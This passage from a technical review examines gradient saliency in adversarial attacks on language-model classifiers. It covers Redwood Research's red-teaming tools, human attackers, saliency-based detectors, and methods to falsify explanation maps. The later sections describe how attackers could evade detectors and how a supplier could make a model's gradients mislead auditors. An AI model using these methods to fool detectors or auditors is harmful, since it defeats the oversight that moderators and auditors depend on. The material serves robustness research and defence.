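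A version of the paper from earlier in 2022 makes a much larger claim, that the tools increased the rate of production tenfold. The claim rests on an informal test with one contractor, who attacked a classifier trained on the hand-written and paraphrased examples. The contractor produced one successful example every 20 minutes with the substitution menu, but only one in three and a half hours without it.

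One success is not enough to estimate a rate. If successes arrive at random at a steady average rate, one in 3.5 hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average as short as 38 minutes per success. The menu would then have made the contractor only 1.9 times as fast, even if the 20-minute figure were exact. The contractor also knew when the menu was missing and found the work much more frustrating without it, which could have affected the result. The later comparison is better evidence, and its smaller speed-up doesn't necessarily contradict the informal test.

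### What the highlighting contributed

The 1.5-fold and 1.7-fold speed-ups are for the highlighting and the substitution menu together. In a later assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the Redwood Research team wrote that it had not analysed the tools separately, and gave the saliency highlighting as an example. The informal test doesn't separate their effects either. Ziegler and colleagues described it as a test of the menu, so the highlights may have stayed on throughout. If neither tool slows people down, the highlighting could account for anything from none to all of the measured speed-up.

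Ziegler told Filan that the saliency map was "a rough guide" to which tokens a contractor should consider replacing. That seems fair. The gradient's length was very good at finding planted tokens in BERT, and DeBERTa is a similar model, but some highlighted tokens will have no substitute that both lowers the score and keeps the injury in the text.

In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, automated attacks succeeded only slightly more often with gradient ranking than with a random order, which is another reason to expect a modest benefit. The ranking could help people more than programs, though. A program can test every substitute for a useless word in a fraction of a second, whereas a person has to open the menu, read the options and work out whether any would still convey the injury. A person can also ignore a bad suggestion and go straight to the verb that describes the wound, which a ranked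 attack can't do.

The team did not systematically compare scores before choosing one. A reader of the project's announcement suggested multiplying each token's embedding and gradient entry by entry, squaring the results and adding them up, and had found that this highlighted important tokens well. This score ranks tokens in the same order as the length of the elementwise product. A member of the team replied that they had tried one or two other scores and that there was much more to try.

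### Failures that remained

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack but did not measurably change its performance on ordinary text. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the language model's sentences contained a new injury. The estimated rate was 0.0030% with the baseline classifier (95% interval 0 to 0.0070%) and 0.0022% with the final one (95% interval 0 to 0.0056%). Each classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals.

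Redwood Research had hoped for a classifier that never let an injury through as far as anyone could tell. In its later assessment, it conceded that it had fallen well short and that the tone of its original announcement had been "too positive". Using the rewriting tool, one of its researchers took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this passage a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

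The contractors had seldom produced anything so blatant. They were told to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury, which encouraged vague and indirect wording. Many also found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. These tricks kept working because the team retrained the classifier only once while collecting rewrites with the tools. Redwood Research suspected that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these rewrites, without becoming more robust to other attacks.

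The paper also speculates that the tools would save much more time on blatant failures than on borderline ones. Part of the passage about the exploding eyes took several rounds of replacing many of its words with the best substitutes, which would have been painstaking by hand. If that guess is right, the timing comparison understates how much the tools help a determined attacker. However, the substitutes came from the menu, so this example is little evidence of whether the yellow highlights helped.

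### Quiz writers

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues had shown highlights to human attackers several years earlier, in *Trick Me If You Can* (2018). They recruited writers of questions for Quizbowl, an academic competition in which teams can interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. Each question is a paragraph of clues ordered from hard to easy. The writers tried to make a computer answer wrongly, or at least later, while keeping the question answerable for people.

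This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of preserving a label, because the writer chooses the answer first and then looks for true clues that the computer can't use. The text doesn't have to stay close to an original. The writers also seem to have kept their questions fair. In a test with 60 adversarial and 60 standard questions, experienced players got 89.7% of the adversarial ones right and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

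The writers worked against two systems. One was a search engine, whose highlights marked words that matched its index of earlier clues. The other was a recurrent network that treated each possible answer as a class, and its highlights came from gradient times input. Unlike Redwood's gradient magnitudes, this score has a sign, which can keep a writer from changing a word that was already misleading the network.

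In the edit logs, one writer saw "ellipse" and "parabola" highlighted in a question about conic sections. Replacing the phrase containing them with a clue about one third of pi r squared times height got the search engine to answer "sphere". Another writer fooled a model by changing the highlighted word "molecules" to "species". But a third repeatedly edited highlighted words without fooling the recurrent network, and eventually gave up.

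Wallace and colleagues report that editing the highlighted words often worked. But they had no comparison group without highlights, and a good quiz writer might have suspected "ellipse" and "parabola" anyway. In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for revealing stock clues, which appear in many earlier questions. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the computer recognised it at once. The writer could have learned this without the highlights, because the interface also showed where in the question the computer first guessed correctly.

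The project's 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Those aimed at the search engine also fooled other systems. A network that averages word embeddings, which no writer had targeted, got 54.1% of standard questions right but only 32.4% of these. Questions aimed at the recurrent network hardly affected the search engine. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network was sensitive to phrasing, while the search engine depended on specific words. A writer who follows one model's highlights may therefore find weaknesses that other models don't share.

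### Crowd workers and single-word swaps

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) studied 43 crowd workers who could only replace single words, whereas the quiz writers had expert knowledge and almost complete freedom. The workers edited IMDB film reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier that was right on 93.8% of its test set. The interface coloured each word by its deletion score, and workers could turn the colours off. They saw the classifier's new prediction after every change and had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on.

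The researchers ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews, then asked other people to rate the sentiment of the results. BAE takes its substitutes from a masked language model. The genetic attack and SememePSO use more elaborate searches.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept their sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
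| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The query column covers only successful attacks that kept the sentiment. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that people produced a valid adversarial example for about 28% of the reviews, against about 92% for TextFooler. The workers were told to preserve the meaning and could read what they wrote, yet they changed the sentiment much more often than any of the programs did. In an earlier exercise that let them ignore meaning and grammar, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time. People are evidently strongly tempted to change the text too much when a live score rewards it. Someone other than the attacker therefore still has to check the label, even when the attacker is human.

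People seem to need far fewer queries than programs, but their figure of 10.9 leaves out the queries needed to compute the colours. Colouring a 200-word review once would take about 200 queries. TextFooler's count presumably includes the queries for its own deletion ranking.

Mozes and colleagues did not compare edits made with and without the colours. Workers could turn the colours off, but this would not have allowed a fair comparison, because those who did so might have been the ones who found the task easy or distrusted the colours.

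### Testing the highlights alone

None of these three projects isolated the effect of highlighting. An experiment could keep the classifier and the starting passages fixed and vary only what the attacker sees. Some passages would have gradient highlights, some none, and some the same highlights shuffled randomly among the tokens. The shuffled version matters because any highlighting might speed people up by giving them somewhere to start. If real highlights worked no better than shuffled ones, the gradient would not be helping.

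Each kind of passage should appear both with and without the substitution menu. With the menu, a person can quickly discover that a highlighted word is useless, so the map may help more when people have to think of substitutes themselves. The main measure would be minutes per success, including time spent on failed attempts. The labellers who judge success shouldn't know which version the attacker saw. Recording how many menus people open would also help, since a good map should reduce that number even if people spend most of their time repairing sentences.

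Assigning the versions at random to each passage would let every contractor work under all conditions, so differences in skill would largely cancel out. But a contractor who learns from the highlights that the classifier reacts strongly to weapons will remember this when the highlights are gone, which will shrink the measured benefit. Giving each contractor only one version avoids this but requires many more contractors.

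The experiment would have to be fairly large. If successes arrive at random at a constant average rate, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up at the 5% significance level requires about 95 successes per condition. A 1.2-fold speed-up, which is more plausible for highlighting alone, requires about 470. At Redwood's rate of 13 minutes per success with both tools, comparing real highlights with shuffled ones would take contractors roughly 225 hours in the 1.2-fold case. That is feasible for a project like Redwood's, which collected 1,584 tool-assisted rewrites for its test set alone.

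## Finding altered words with saliency, and falsifying the map

Defenders can also use saliency. They see only the text that reaches the classifier, and they want to know which of its words, if any, an attacker has substituted.

### Why a planted word might stand out

In *TextShield*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that altered words should have high saliency. An idealised gradient attack moves each word's embedding by a step proportional to its gradient, so the words with the largest gradients move furthest. However, real attacks replace one word's embedding with another's. The argument also concerns the gradients of the original text, whereas the defender can compute gradients only for the altered text.

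A better reason is that an attack tries many substitutes and keeps the ones that most disrupt the classifier's prediction, so the wrong answer may depend on just a few words. Most attacks also stop as soon as the predicted class changes, which leaves the text close to the decision boundary.

Loss gradients grow throughout a text when the prediction is close to the decision boundary. In a classifier with one logit, the length of the loss gradient for the predicted class is the length of the logit's gradient multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of that class. This factor is 0.01 at *p* = 0.99 and 0.4 at *p* = 0.6, so the loss gradients are 40 times as long at the lower probability if the logit gradients are the same. This helps a defender notice an attacked text but not find the altered words, because the factor is the same for every word.

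Backdoor triggers should be easier to find, because the model has been trained so that one token determines its output, much as in the planted-token tests. Das and colleagues multiply two scores for each token: how far the attention it receives exceeds the average for the text, and its gradient length divided by the average gradient length. If the token with the highest product in a text passes a threshold set on clean data, their defence corrupts one or two characters of that token and runs the classifier again.

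### Masking the most salient tokens

Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, built a detector that needs no training:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the predicted class and rank the tokens by its L2 length.
2. Replace the highest-ranked tokens, between one and three in the reported results, with mask tokens.
3. Run the classifier again and square the change in the probability of the class it first predicted.
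4. Flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

The method assumes that the classifier's error on an attacked text depends heavily on a carefully chosen substitute, while a clean text has enough context to make up for a few missing words. When one token was masked in IMDB reviews, the average squared change for RoBERTa was 32.5% for attacked reviews and 2.8% for clean ones.

GradMask had to flag 6.7% of clean IMDB reviews to catch 95% of those that TextFooler had altered. An earlier detector based on rare words had to flag 86.5%. GradMask's false-alarm rate rose to 35.4% on the much shorter SST-2 reviews. It was 91.4% on WinoGrande, a reasoning test in which one or two words decide the answer, although the attack there was PWWS and the classifier was a larger RoBERTa. Even at 6.7%, most flags would be false alarms if attacks were rare. If one review in 1,000 had been altered, only about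 one in 70 flagged reviews would be an attack.

Much of what GradMask detects is the classifier's low confidence on attacked texts. Moon and colleagues compared it with a detector that looks only at the probability of the predicted class. They measured how often each detector gives a random attacked text a more suspicious score than a random clean one. For PWWS attacks on RoBERTa, GradMask did so 95.4% of the time on IMDB, against 92.2% for confidence alone, but on SST-2 it did so 85.5% of the time, against 87.9%. When both detectors were set to catch 95% of attacked texts, GradMask raised fewer false alarms on both datasets.

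In a second comparison, the researchers masked every token in turn and kept the largest change, instead of using the gradient to choose a token. On 100 pairs of clean and attacked news texts, this lowered the score from 94.0% to 73.7%. The exhaustive search found influential words in clean texts too, with an average squared change of 41%, compared with about 3% for the token with the longest gradient. The gradient therefore worked better partly because it usually did not pick the word whose removal mattered most in a clean text.

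GradMask did not have to find all the altered words, because masking one of several necessary substitutes can be enough to undo an attack. For RoBERTa, its five highest-ranked tokens included 72% of the altered words on IMDB and 49% on AG News. For DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the figures were 48% and 32%, but TextFooler's texts were still easy to detect.

TextShield's detector uses four kinds of saliency: the average of the gradient's entries, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. An LSTM processes each list of scores, and a final layer combines the four outputs. Shen and colleagues tested the detector on attacks it had not been trained on, and obtained F1 scores between 89.9% and 97.5% for BERT.

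If the detector flags a text, TextShield replaces the text's high-scoring words with their most frequent synonyms. This raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%.

### Does the ranking matter?

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (AAAI 2026) tests the choice of words more directly. It ranks the words of a text by importance and masks the top 20 one at a time. After each masking, it averages the network's last-layer vectors and measures the shift from the original average as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. A small bidirectional LSTM takes the shifts and importance scores in text order and classifies the text as an attack or not.

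The paper compares four rankings. The gradient ranking sums the L2 lengths for a word's pieces. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and Grad-SAM multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The fourth ranking is random. The tests use reviews from IMDB and Yelp and news from AG News, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa as the victim models. The attacks are TextFooler, the character-level DeepWordBug, and BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model.

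Masking words shifted the vectors of attacked texts nearly twice as much as those of clean texts, however the words were chosen. The average ratio was 1.93 for gradients, 1.91 for attention rollout, 1.84 for Grad-SAM and 1.88 for random words. The attacked texts shifted more in 88.9% of the experiments.

Choosing 20 words at random will hit some altered ones, since 20 words are nearly half of an average news text. But the gradient ranking found many more altered words than random choice, and its ratio was hardly higher, so the instability seems to affect the whole text. In the paper's illustration, masking the substitute "terrible" causes twice the shift that masking the original "awful" does, but the averages don't show that altered words are generally less stable than their neighbours.

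The ranking had a larger effect on detection. This table gives accuracy averaged over the three datasets and two victims. The "Sharpness" detector measures how steeply the loss can rise near the input.

| Detector | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, random words | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPS, attention rollout | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| GPS, Grad-SAM | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
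| GPS, gradient length | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TextShield | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sharpness | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The gradient ranking beat random choice in all 18 combinations of dataset, victim and attack. For TextFooler on AG News with RoBERTa, it scored 0.887, compared with 0.775 for random choice. The paper claims accuracy above 85%, but against BERT-Attack the gradient version reached that level in only one of six cases. The TextShield figures come from a reimplementation because its official code was not available.

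The comparison with random words changes both which words are masked and what scores the LSTM receives. The gradient version gives the LSTM the gradient lengths, while the random version gives every chosen word a score of 1. The lengths come from the loss for the predicted class, so they also carry information about the classifier's confidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the lengths and not from masking better words. Masking the words selected by gradient length, but hiding the lengths from the LSTM, could separate the two effects.

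### Locating the altered words

The gradient was the best of the four rankings at finding altered words. On Yelp with RoBERTa, its top 20 words included more than 80% of the altered words in texts that had between one and six. For the most heavily altered texts, attention rollout found fewer than 40%. All the rankings did worse on the long IMDB reviews.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* also scores each ranking by how close to the top it puts the altered words, with 1 as a perfect score. For TextFooler on AG News with RoBERTa, the plain gradient scores more than 0.7 and integrated gradients about 0.64. Detection was also less accurate with integrated gradients, at 0.823 even with 100 steps.

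For word-level attacks, rankings that located altered words better tended to give better attack detection. The rank correlation was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug it was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, even though its attacks were the easiest to detect. On IMDB, the detector identified them with at least 92.9% accuracy whichever ranking it used, including the random one. DeepWordBug's misspellings probably disturb the text's vector so much that it hardly matters which words the detector masks.

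A detector trained on misspellings also does poorly at detecting synonyms. A GPS detector trained on DeepWordBug had an F1 score of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. When trained on TextFooler, it scored 0.839 on BERT-Attack.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Neither the GradMask paper nor the GPS paper tested against an attacker trying to avoid detection. The attacks in their experiments aimed only to change the class, and most stopped once they had. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep editing until the classifier is confidently wrong, as HotFlip did with most news texts.

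Redundant substitutes would also help such an attacker. If two substitutes are each enough to produce the wrong answer, neither would rank highly, and masking either one would leave the wrong answer in place. An attacker with access to the detector could add the detector's score to the search and reject any edit that raises the score too much.

The extra edits these tactics require make a text less natural and leave less room under the similarity limits. The published detection rates measure how well the detectors recognise particular attack programs, not how much these drawbacks limit attackers. A defender should expect lower rates once attackers adapt.

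### A model with misleading gradients

Somebody can also falsify the defender's saliency map by adding to the classifier a function that is almost zero on every text but has steep slopes there.

For example, we can add 0.01 · sin(1000*t*) to the output of the classifier for "plot not dull", where *t* is the first coordinate of the first token's embedding. This changes the output by at most 0.01, but the added term's slope can reach 10. Here the first token is "plot" and *t* = 1, so the output rises by 0.008 and the gradient at "plot" changes from (−0.9, 0.9) to about (4.7, 0.9). The gradient's magnitude rises from 1.27 to 4.8, far above the 1.30 for "not".

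*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, by Wang and colleagues, shows that a trained classifier's saliency maps can be manipulated while its predictions barely change. They merged the classifier with a second network that had large gradients at chosen tokens but almost no effect on the predictions. The resulting maps highlighted irrelevant tokens, such as the first word or common function words.

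An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's gradient map if the model's supplier has an interest in the result. A lender could supply a classifier that relies on applicants' names and manipulate it so that the map highlights something else. Testing accuracy won't reveal the manipulation, because it leaves the predictions unchanged. Changing the names and rerunning the classifier would reveal that it relies on them, since that test uses only the outputs.

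### An edited text with a different map

A person who controls only the text can also change the map without changing the label. In the earlier example, *f* = *ab*, the output at *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 is 6, and the gradient magnitudes are 3 and 2. If synonyms change the values to *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the output is still 6 but the magnitudes are 2 and 3, so the second word now ranks first.

Sinha, Chen and colleagues searched for such edits in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), as did Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022). Both attacks swap words to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same.

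The changed map can still be faithful. In the product example, it correctly describes the slopes at the new point. Two texts with similar wording and the same label can have different maps. Even harmless noun swaps changed a transformer's maps considerably in Ding and Koehn's tests.

This matters when people act on the explanation. A moderator might allow a borderline post because the map highlights a harmless word, and whoever wrote the post could have chosen the wording to produce that result. The moderator could check whether the highlighted word stays the same across several paraphrases, though agreement wouldn't prove that the map is right.

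### A wrong label with a normal map

In *AdvChar*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues present an attack that changes the label while keeping the map close to the original. It takes the importance scores from the map, then replaces a character in the most important token with a lookalike. If the label hasn't changed, it moves on to the next token. It stops if the order of importance changes too much. In one example, replacing the first "e" in "unexpected" with "є" reversed the predicted sentiment of a film review.

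The attack needs the victim's labels and maps but not its weights. Against seven classifiers with gradient saliency maps, it succeeded on 70% to 79% of SST-2 reviews and 65% to 75% of AG News texts. With LIME explanations, it succeeded on about 80% of questions from Yahoo Answers. It changed about two characters per text on average.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured similarity as the overlap between the original and new maps divided by their combined extent, so identical maps score 1. With gradient maps on SST-2, the highest score for any classifier was 0.71, so the new maps were similar to the originals but not identical. TextBugger, which doesn't try to preserve the map, scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on SST-2.

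A gradient-magnitude map can stay the same when the label changes. In a classifier with a single logit *z*, the score for one class is *z* and the score for the other is −*z*. Their gradients point in opposite directions but have the same length, so both classes have the same magnitude map. A map that highlights "unexpected" therefore can't show whether the classifier predicted positive or negative.

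A normal-looking map is therefore no evidence that the label is right. A second explanation method may help, since an altered text that keeps the original's map under one method often doesn't keep it under another. Texts designed to preserve LIME's maps on SST-2 had similarity scores of only 0.14 to 0.18 when the researchers compared gradient maps instead. But a moderator normally has no original text to compare with, and the second map may look plausible too.

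Cleaning the text works better against this attack. Converting lookalike letters to ordinary ones and removing invisible characters cut its success rate on SST-2 to 14% for BERT, 18% for DistilBERT and 22% for GPT-2. This cleaning wouldn't stop an attack that used ordinary words.

### Flat gradients as a false defence

Some attacks depend on gradients, so a defender might try to remove the gradients. One way is to add a step that replaces each incoming embedding with the nearest row of the embedding table. The embeddings of real text are already rows of the table, so the step doesn't change the classifier's output on any text. But a tiny change to an embedding now has no effect, because the step sends it back to the same row. Every gradient is therefore zero, and so is every replacement estimate, which means HotFlip's estimates no longer distinguish damaging swaps from useless ones.

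A query-based attack would have exactly the same success rate, because it scores deletions and tests substitutes using only the classifier's outputs, which haven't changed. Even a gradient-ranked attack would still work to some extent. Every word would be tied at zero, so its order would be arbitrary, but random orders did only slightly worse on average than gradient rankings in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

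An attacker who has the weights can also skip the extra step in the backward pass and recover the original gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) demonstrated this kind of workaround on defended image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

A defence can unintentionally flatten or distort gradients, so resisting a gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness. A stronger test adds attacks that don't use gradients, under the same constraints, and exhaustive search where the number of edits is small enough. If these succeed much more often than the gradient attack, the gradients failed to reveal some of the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on HotFlip's examples had a large gap between these success rates, although that doesn't prove that its gradients were flat.
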